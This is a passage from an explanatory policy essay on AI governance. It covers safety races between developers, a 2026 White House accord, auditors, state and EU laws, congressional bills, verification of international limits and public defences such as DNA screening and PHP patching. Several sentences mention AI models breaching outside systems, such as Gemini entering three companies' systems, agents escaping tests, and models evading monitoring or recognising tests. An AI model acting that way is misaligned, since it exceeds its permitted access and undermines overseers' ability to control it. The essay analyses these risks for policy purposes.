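| Shared downside | Everyone does worse when all are careless | Liability for the harm |

The two-company table in the first section shows how these factors work together. Let $p$ be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is $5p$ from care and $6p + (1 - p) = 5p + 1$ from speed, so trust alone never makes care the better choice.

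If large customers avoid a company that is the only careless one, its payoff falls from 6 to 4. Speed is then worth $3p + 1$, so care is better if $p$ is above 50%. If government contracts also raise a careful company's payoff from 0 to 0.5 when its rival cheats, the threshold falls to 33%. An inspector's report that B is keeping its promises therefore can't change A's decision in the original game, but it can once cheating has a lower payoff.

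Companies have tried to lower the stakes of competition on their own. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. But OpenAI would have had to decide which project qualified, and a company in second place has strong reasons to doubt that the leader is careful enough.

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information is useful for problems like the fault in Irregular's hacking tests. But the forum can't fine a member that hides an incident, and it has no authority over developers that never joined.

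The Frontier Model Forum has no government regulator that can penalise its members, and experience in other industries suggests that this matters. The American chemical industry has a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, and the nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator, monitors the scheme and can impose meaningful penalties.

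### The antitrust problem

Competition law protects customers from companies that agree to compete less. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but the law protects it because customers pay less. A race to cut safety work, by contrast, harms the public. An agreement to delay new models is harder to judge, because it could reduce the risk of a disaster but also leave customers with older models at higher prices.

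Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Whatever the court decides, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public discussion of the pace of AI development.

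In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share warnings about security flaws, since sharing them doesn't require anyone to sell less or later. Relying on guidance for a joint pause would be riskier, because a pause restricts what customers can buy. A law that imposes the same waiting period on every developer avoids most of this problem because the companies don't have to make an agreement with one another.

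### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

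1. *Internal controls* that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal team* that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator* that assesses the controls.
4. *An independent committee of the board* that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

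These layers fit the summer's failures quite well. OpenAI, for example, was not running its usual monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and a team assigned to check the controls might have noticed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord has no legal force, though according to its text it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". They add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies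 were accepting responsibility.

The accord initially had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also describes the standards as "internal", so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. Each company only has to "aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

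The accord covers the three leading developers, and it took effect far sooner than a law could have. But Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). No Chinese developer signed either.

Letting a regulated company write its own rules risks *capture*, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. The four layers are still worth having, because a company that follows them will be safer than one that doesn't. But the drafters included no limit on the pace of development, no penalties and no requirement that a company publish its auditor's findings. These omissions are the clearest sign of the industry's influence. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks requires liability, regulation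 and a change in the race.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can tell rivals and the public whether a company is doing what it promised, which the company can't credibly do for itself. The auditor can do this without revealing the company's commercial secrets.

Most evaluators see what a developer chooses to show them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the strongest independent groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, as surviving "on whatever access they can negotiate". Even with unusually good access at Anthropic, METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Working inside a company makes it easier for embedded evaluators to notice what is missing, but doesn't give them a right to publish it.

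The American government has a similar problem. An executive order from June 2026 set up a review of the most capable models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the review as voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline it.

Whoever pays the evaluators can influence them. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would rule out paying for a favorable result. But an auditor that earned $5 million a year from a developer and hoped to keep the contract for another five years would still have $25 million at stake in staying on good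 terms, even though no single payment depended on its findings.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund for evaluations, with a regulator assigning an evaluator to each company. Evaluators' pay would then not depend on pleasing a particular developer. They might still hope for a job at a company they evaluate, as Karpf warned, so the rules would also need to require a waiting period before they could join it.

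The accord leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both articles come from firms that sell audits and would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. The concern is still sound, because if every developer may choose its own auditor, the least demanding one can win the most business, and auditors face the same race to the bottom that their reports are supposed to prevent.

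Licensing would set minimum standards for auditors, but it wouldn't give them a way to test whether a model is safe. The Washington Examiner article concedes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to count a model as safe. It sees this as a reason to build a market of private verifiers, which could attract money and talent to the problem. Auditors can already check whether a company's logs cover every test or whether its network is properly isolated, but they can't certify that a model is aligned if it recognises tests. A certificate that doesn't separate these checks from a judgement about alignment could do harm by giving customers and governments unjustified confidence.

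### What state and European law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares them, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable models there, and they can use its code of practice to show that they comply.

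| | Applies from | Main requirements | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California (SB 53)** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| **New York (RAISE Act)** | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| **Illinois (SB 315)** | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |
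| **EU code of practice** | August 2025 | Write a safety framework that covers four named risks, report on models and serious incidents | Yes, with exceptions |

These laws are strongest on information sharing. They do less to set a common minimum standard, because the American ones mostly let each company write its own framework and then require the company to follow it, which is easy if the framework is vague. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this approach to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which several states put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

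The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share offering. A fine that small deters companies mainly through bad publicity.

#### The risks these laws leave out

The state laws define a catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries or property damage that could arise from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If 60 people died in separate incidents after bad replies from a chatbot, those deaths would not meet the threshold. Job losses and a gradual loss of human influence fall outside the definition however large they become. So does an executive quietly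 training a model to serve their own interests, unless an incident that meets the threshold follows.

The definition of a reportable incident also matters. An early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have counted some incidents that harmed nobody, while the state definitions mostly require death, injury or property loss. Google's Gemini apparently harmed nobody when it entered three companies' systems and stopped by itself, so a law that requires harm could miss the kind of warning other developers need. However, the state laws cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the federal draft left out.

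The EU code is broader because it covers harmful manipulation, which is why OpenAI's legal document covers it too. But the code is not designed to protect workers from losing their jobs, and a company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025. The AI Act still binds companies that refuse, but they must show that they comply in some other way.

#### Small developers

Rules can burden small companies far more than large ones. A $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but half at one that earns $10 million. Large developers can therefore support regulation in good faith and still benefit when it drives out competitors. New York's law avoids this by applying its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

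Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn little from a model that anyone can use for an attack. The Great American AI Act would have excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer. Basing the duty on what a model can do would make more sense, with the government paying for small developers' tests. Those tests would cost the public little compared with the harm from one badly filtered release.

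### Proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer (2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
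|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

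The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing everything listed in this section's first table, and it overlaps with the law Amodei proposed in November. Its sponsors have published only an outline, which includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer so far.

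#### Who has to prove what

A government that has only the power to block models must show that a model is dangerous to keep it off the market. Requiring approval shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the model is safe enough before selling it.

The difference is largest when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but thought the company's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. With that evidence, a regulator that had to show danger probably could not have blocked the models, while a developer that had to show safety might not have got them approved. Requiring approval is therefore safer, but it would also hold back many harmless models, and a cautious regulator could delay useful products for years.

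Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A hidden fault that might appear in some later situation would be hard to call imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as the same set of proposals the company had been making since June.

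*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's own proposal to turn recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Legislators can't easily do without such drafts, because the companies know the most about the technology. A useful test for regulatory capture is whether a proposal would force the company that wrote it to do something burdensome that it wasn't already doing.

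#### State laws and speed

Leading companies often want one federal law in place of many state laws. A single standard would be simpler, but if Congress replaces state laws with a weak federal one, developers end up with less regulation than before. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that a September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws. The three current proposals avoid that objection by treating federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, but companies will probably press for an override in return for their support.

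Congress can move fast at the start, but the later stages take longer. The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks (*Congress moves at tech pace*). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Anthropic released its latest generation of models about ten weeks after the one before, and at that rate it would release seven or eight more generations in those 18 months. A law that names particular tests would therefore be out of date when it took effect, so Congress would do better to let the regulator choose and revise the tests.

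### Liability and insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, even without inspectors, because they expect to pay for it. It works best for accidents involving a single product, where a victim can identify the developer. It is poorly suited to failures caused by interactions between several companies' agents, and to disasters that cost more than a company owns.

Compulsory insurance could help with disasters that would cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it had to insure the full amount, the premium would be at least $500 million a year. It could lower the premium only by convincing the insurer that it had become safer,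 and the insurer would then want to inspect it.

No insurer is likely to cover $500 billion, and nobody has the accident records needed to price a catastrophe that has never happened. American nuclear law partly solves this problem by making all reactor operators contribute when an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety and share safety methods with them, since a rival's accident would cost every developer money.

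### Agreements between countries

An American law can bind American companies and, to some extent, anyone who sells to Americans, but it can't stop a developer in China from publishing a model's weights. Companies might also move to a country with weaker rules, and Askell and colleagues warn that this could lead governments to compete to regulate less.

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. It would be useful if, say, an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital. The Chinese government might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack if the United States had no trusted way to explain what had happened. The channel would let the two governments share information in an emergency, but it wouldn't limit what either country's developers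 may build. President Trump made clear that he didn't want much more cooperation than that, because the United States was ahead.

Modest agreements can lead to stronger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. But nine years is a very long time in AI development, and by 1972 each side could use satellites to count much of the other's arsenal.

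On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Coverage would be excellent if every member signed. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot punish members, so the compact would probably contain principles that each country then has to turn into law.

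*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Developers make the same argument about acting alone. It is a reasonable argument for delaying a limit on the pace of AI development, since Britain can't slow the frontier by itself, but a weak one for delaying rules on reporting incidents, which would be useful even if no other country adopted them.

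Many governments would struggle to carry out an agreement today. The World Internet Conference's November report assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Sharing information across borders was another of the clearest gaps. A shared duty to report incidents would therefore be a sensible first agreement, because it needs much less trust than a limit on development.

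### What it would take to verify a joint limit

Countries will hold back only if they can check that others are doing the same. How hard it is to check depends on what they agree to limit.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to see | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Numbers of chips, electricity use and training records | Train at a secret site, or split one run into several |
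| A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Records of which models staff and agents use | Use the new model under an old one's name |
| Safeguards before release | Test results and access to the model | Show inspectors a safer version than the one on sale |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check from outside. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city uses, so a large site is hard to hide. At declared sites, inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a share $f$ of the chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors check $k$ chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

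$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

If a developer uses 1% of its chips to break the rules, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching it. If it uses 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, but training a model on so small a share of the chips would also take much longer.

A fixed cap on computing power gradually stops working, because developers learn to do more with the same chips. In an example from Anthropic's policy, efficiency triples in a normal year. A cap of 100 units would have to fall to about 33 after one year and 11 after two to hold capabilities steady. Eventually the permitted amount would be so small that many companies and universities would exceed it, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch.

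A waiting period avoids that problem, but satellites and electricity meters can't reveal which model an engineer is using, so someone has to look inside the company. Embedded evaluators could do this within one country, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its leading developers' records. A neutral inspectorate could read them instead and report only whether a developer had complied. Monitoring software could do the same if both sides had examined it and neither could alter it, but designing it to resist the most capable state hackers would be at least as hard as protecting model weights from them.

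Verification needs to limit what a cheat can gain, even if it doesn't catch every violation immediately. Suppose everyone agrees to pause, one developer secretly continues at normal speed, and reliable inspections happen every three months. The cheat gains at most three months before the others find out and resume development. If the United States led by six months, it would still be ahead after discovering that China had cheated. China would be in a worse position if an American company cheated, because the gap could grow from six months to nine. China would therefore have reason to demand more frequent inspections or some compensation for starting behind.

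A country outside the agreement can keep developing AI without breaking it, so members can delay the frontier only for as long as they stay ahead of that country's developers. Today, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every developer close to the frontier. That share would shrink each year as chips and training methods spread, unless the two countries used their control over the supply of advanced chips to bring others in.

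## Public defences that do not depend on developers

Even if every developer agreed to recall a model, they could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. Public defences would still help because they reduce harm regardless of which model someone uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this *adaptation*, meaning reducing the expected harm from AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities exist" and how far they have spread.

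In the earlier example of 100 attackers, developer A's perfect safeguard prevented only 12% of the successful attacks. Even a mediocre public defence that lowers every attacker's chance of success from 5% to 4.4% prevents just as many, and attackers can't get around it by changing models.

### Biology: screening, surveillance and stockpiles

Engineering a dangerous virus almost always requires synthetic DNA. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost $300,000 in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the strategy. A supplier can screen both the order and the customer. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% are in the United States, China and the EU, so rules from a few governments could cover most of the market.

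One careless supplier might seem enough to make screening pointless, as in a weakest-link problem. IFP disagrees, provided that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. A simplified version of its model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, half of the blocked orders lead to an arrest, and an attacker who is still free tries another supplier at random. If a share $c$ of suppliers screen, the attacker eventually gets the DNA with probability

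$$\frac{1 - 0.9c}{1 - 0.45c}.$$

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

The first 20 points of screening coverage lower the attacker's chance by only 10 points, while the last 20 lower it by 26. IFP's fuller model gives a similar result, with little benefit until coverage passes 50–60%. The strategy aims for more than 80% by 2030. But whatever the coverage, an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can go straight to one of them.

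Coverage seems to be a bigger problem than the screening software. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences in a blinded set that NIST, the US standards agency, sent to the tools' developers. These were baseline sequences, though, which nobody had disguised. Other tests have found that some suppliers who claim to screen do it badly.

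On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA synthesis screening, previously voluntary, a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An offender can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

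The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close that gap. The policy is also in some tension with IFP's strategy, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker can probably find out too. A law covering every supplier would solve both problems within the United States. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, which leaves out the many already in use.

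Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the American rules may still lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. At least one German supplier had already started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

If an attacker gets through, the next defence is to notice the outbreak early. Most wastewater tests look for a virus chosen in advance, so they miss anything unexpected. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) explains that sequencing all the genetic material in a sample avoids this problem, though Matus and Harrison's company sells the service. Analysts could then flag any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, even if nobody has seen it before. If infections double every four days, finding the outbreak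 12 days earlier means finding it at an eighth of the size.

Britain's health security agency is adding £3 million to a wastewater programme that can test one sample for many pathogens (UKHSA, *Sewage detectives*, 2026). In the United States, an expert panel convened by the Government Accountability Office found that no central authority directs surveillance across federal agencies and that the agencies' data systems lack common standards (CIDRAP, *GAO to HHS*).

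Early warning is useful only if people can act on it. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd recommends stockpiles of protective equipment for essential workers, cleaner indoor air, and vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly. These measures can work without blocking all transmission. If each infected person would otherwise infect an average of three others, blocking 70% of transmission lowers that average to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks.

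CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July, American health agencies estimated they needed $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for pandemics and other health emergencies. With flat funding, they would get about $20 billion. Agencies have a reason to ask for more than they need, but even half of the gap would be over $16 billion.

### Cybersecurity: the race to fix PHP

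Software defences depend on maintainers to write a fix and on everyone who runs the software to install it before attackers strike. In October 2026 both groups had to hurry because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to take over a server without a password.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit turns up one of the flaws, but PHP's maintainers can't agree on a fix |
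| Early August 2026 | Researchers at the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, work out how to exploit PHP |
| August to October | A small group prepares the fix in secret |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | Details leak on forums, and Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, and owners take hundreds of websites offline |

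The longest delay came before anyone thought there was an emergency. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the PHP Foundation explained that every possible fix risked breaking other software, nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. Postponing the fix for such a flaw was defensible when exploiting it took rare skill, but AI has made postponement a worse choice. Other projects have probably put off fixing similar flaws.

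Writing the fix then took about ten weeks. It changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI emphasised that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon saw the attempted attack four days before the fix came out. Even a website that installed the fix immediately had therefore been vulnerable to someone who knew the method.

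Once a fix is published, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. When WordPress, which runs many websites, patched a serious flaw on 17 July, attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later (UT Austin RSOC, *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, 2026). A website whose owner took 24 hours to install the fix was open to attack for more than 22 hours. Automatic updates could close most of this gap. A developer could not do so by making its own models refuse to help attackers, because open-weight models can already turn published fixes into exploits.

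Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that defenders had largely averted mass hacks of PHP sites by the end of October. Some people in the industry have since wondered whether the response was excessive, a question Irei (2026) took up in December in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The lack of damage can't settle that question, because so many owners patched their sites or took them offline.

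### Jobs and income

For workers, the equivalent of a public defence is help they get no matter which company's AI replaced them. Besides the training grants, tax credits and income support in Anthropic's framework, Amodei proposes wage insurance and better matching of workers to jobs. He suggests paying for long-term income support with taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Only governments can provide this help on the necessary scale, and they have tried most of these measures before.

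*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference when someone who loses a job takes a worse-paid one. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade offered it to people aged 50 and over, covering half the lost pay, up to a total of $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 a year would get $5,000 a year for two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appeared to pay for itself.

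That is encouraging, but the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. It also would not have helped the people AI seems to be affecting first. The payroll data show employers hiring fewer young people, and a graduate who never got a first job has no lost wage to insure.

*Retraining* has a mixed record. A large randomised trial of federally funded training in the United States found no clear gain in earnings within 30 months. Programmes that screen applicants carefully and train them for specific jobs local employers need to fill have done much better, including in randomised trials. These programmes are harder to expand, and AI makes it harder to predict which jobs employers will still need to fill when the course ends.

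*Income support* doesn't require anyone to predict that. In one American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group, so the payments didn't cause most of them to stop working. The trial can't show what would happen if millions of people received the money because there was no work for them. Paying ten million people $1,000 a month would cost $120 billion a year.

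### What developers can contribute

A developer can give defenders its best model before attackers have anything similar, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. It can also make defenders' work easier. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that puts a watermark in proteins designed with AI, so that DNA suppliers could tell where a sequence came from (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). The watermark won't identify an attacker who uses a design tool that doesn't add one, but it could help suppliers clear legitimate orders faster.

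Developers can also help by providing data and money. Their usage records could give governments earlier warning of which jobs are at risk, and OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund the income trial. Paying a few more specialists to maintain PHP would have cost any large developer very little and might have ended the two-year delay.

However, no developer controls whether these defences work. OpenAI's model helped find an attack on PHP, but thousands of website owners still had to install the fix. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't treat its contribution as a substitute for safeguards on its own models, which it can decide on by itself.

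### Where public defences fall short

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". Defences can also become outdated. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that screening only gene-length DNA orders is no longer enough, because new techniques let people assemble genomes from short pieces. They remain optimistic about screening shorter pieces, but accept that the whole approach might one day work less well than they had hoped. Even good defences can arrive late. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccines, although the rollout was the fastest in history.

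Public defences can't undo some kinds of harm: a software patch doesn't recover data already stolen, and a vaccine doesn't help people who died while scientists were developing it. The case for developers preventing misuse is strongest where the first successful attack could do enormous harm, so their safeguards against biological weapons remain valuable even with good public defences.

Resilience helps least against loss of control, which Todd describes as "a mistake that can only be made once". People usually improve their defences by learning from failures, but here they might not get a second attempt. A capable misaligned system could also look for routes that defenders had overlooked, and it might be running the monitoring they rely on. Patched software and DNA screening would still close some routes and could give people time to respond to a weaker system. But they can't make a much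 more capable system safe, so this risk has to be reduced mainly before such a system exists.

### Who should pay

One objection is that the public pays for the defences while developers earn the profits. For many defences, the public would still be better off paying than going without. IFP cites an estimate that every £1 Britain spends on mandatory DNA screening would bring £3.50 in benefits. That return is a reason to have the screening, but someone other than the public could pay for it.

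One way to fund these defences is to charge users of the protected product. American airline passengers pay $5.60 per one-way trip towards security screening. Checking a DNA customer costs about $14 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical order costs $70–210, so suppliers could add the cheaper check to the price without losing many customers. The PHP Foundation wants companies that rely on PHP to fund the language's security (Constantin, 2026, in *A structural failure*). Charging users is practical, but it doesn't make AI developers pay for the risk they add.

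A levy on developers could help fund these defences. In the first section's example, AI raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 5%, so developers could fairly pay four fifths of the cost of defending against it. Taxpayers should still pay much of the cost of wastewater monitoring and vaccines, which they would need for natural pandemics anyway. The levy should be lower for developers with better safeguards, because a flat charge on revenue would give them no reason to improve those safeguards.

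Revenue is a poor measure of danger, so governments could charge for large amounts of computing power instead. This would cover more of the people who run open-weight models, but hospitals and universities that use AI harmlessly would also have to pay.

Liability could also make developers pay some of the cost, but after a cyberattack or a pandemic it may be impossible to tell whose model helped, particularly if the attacker used several or ran one on a private computer. Courts also award damages only after the harm, when it is too late to build a stockpile, whereas a levy can pay for one in advance.
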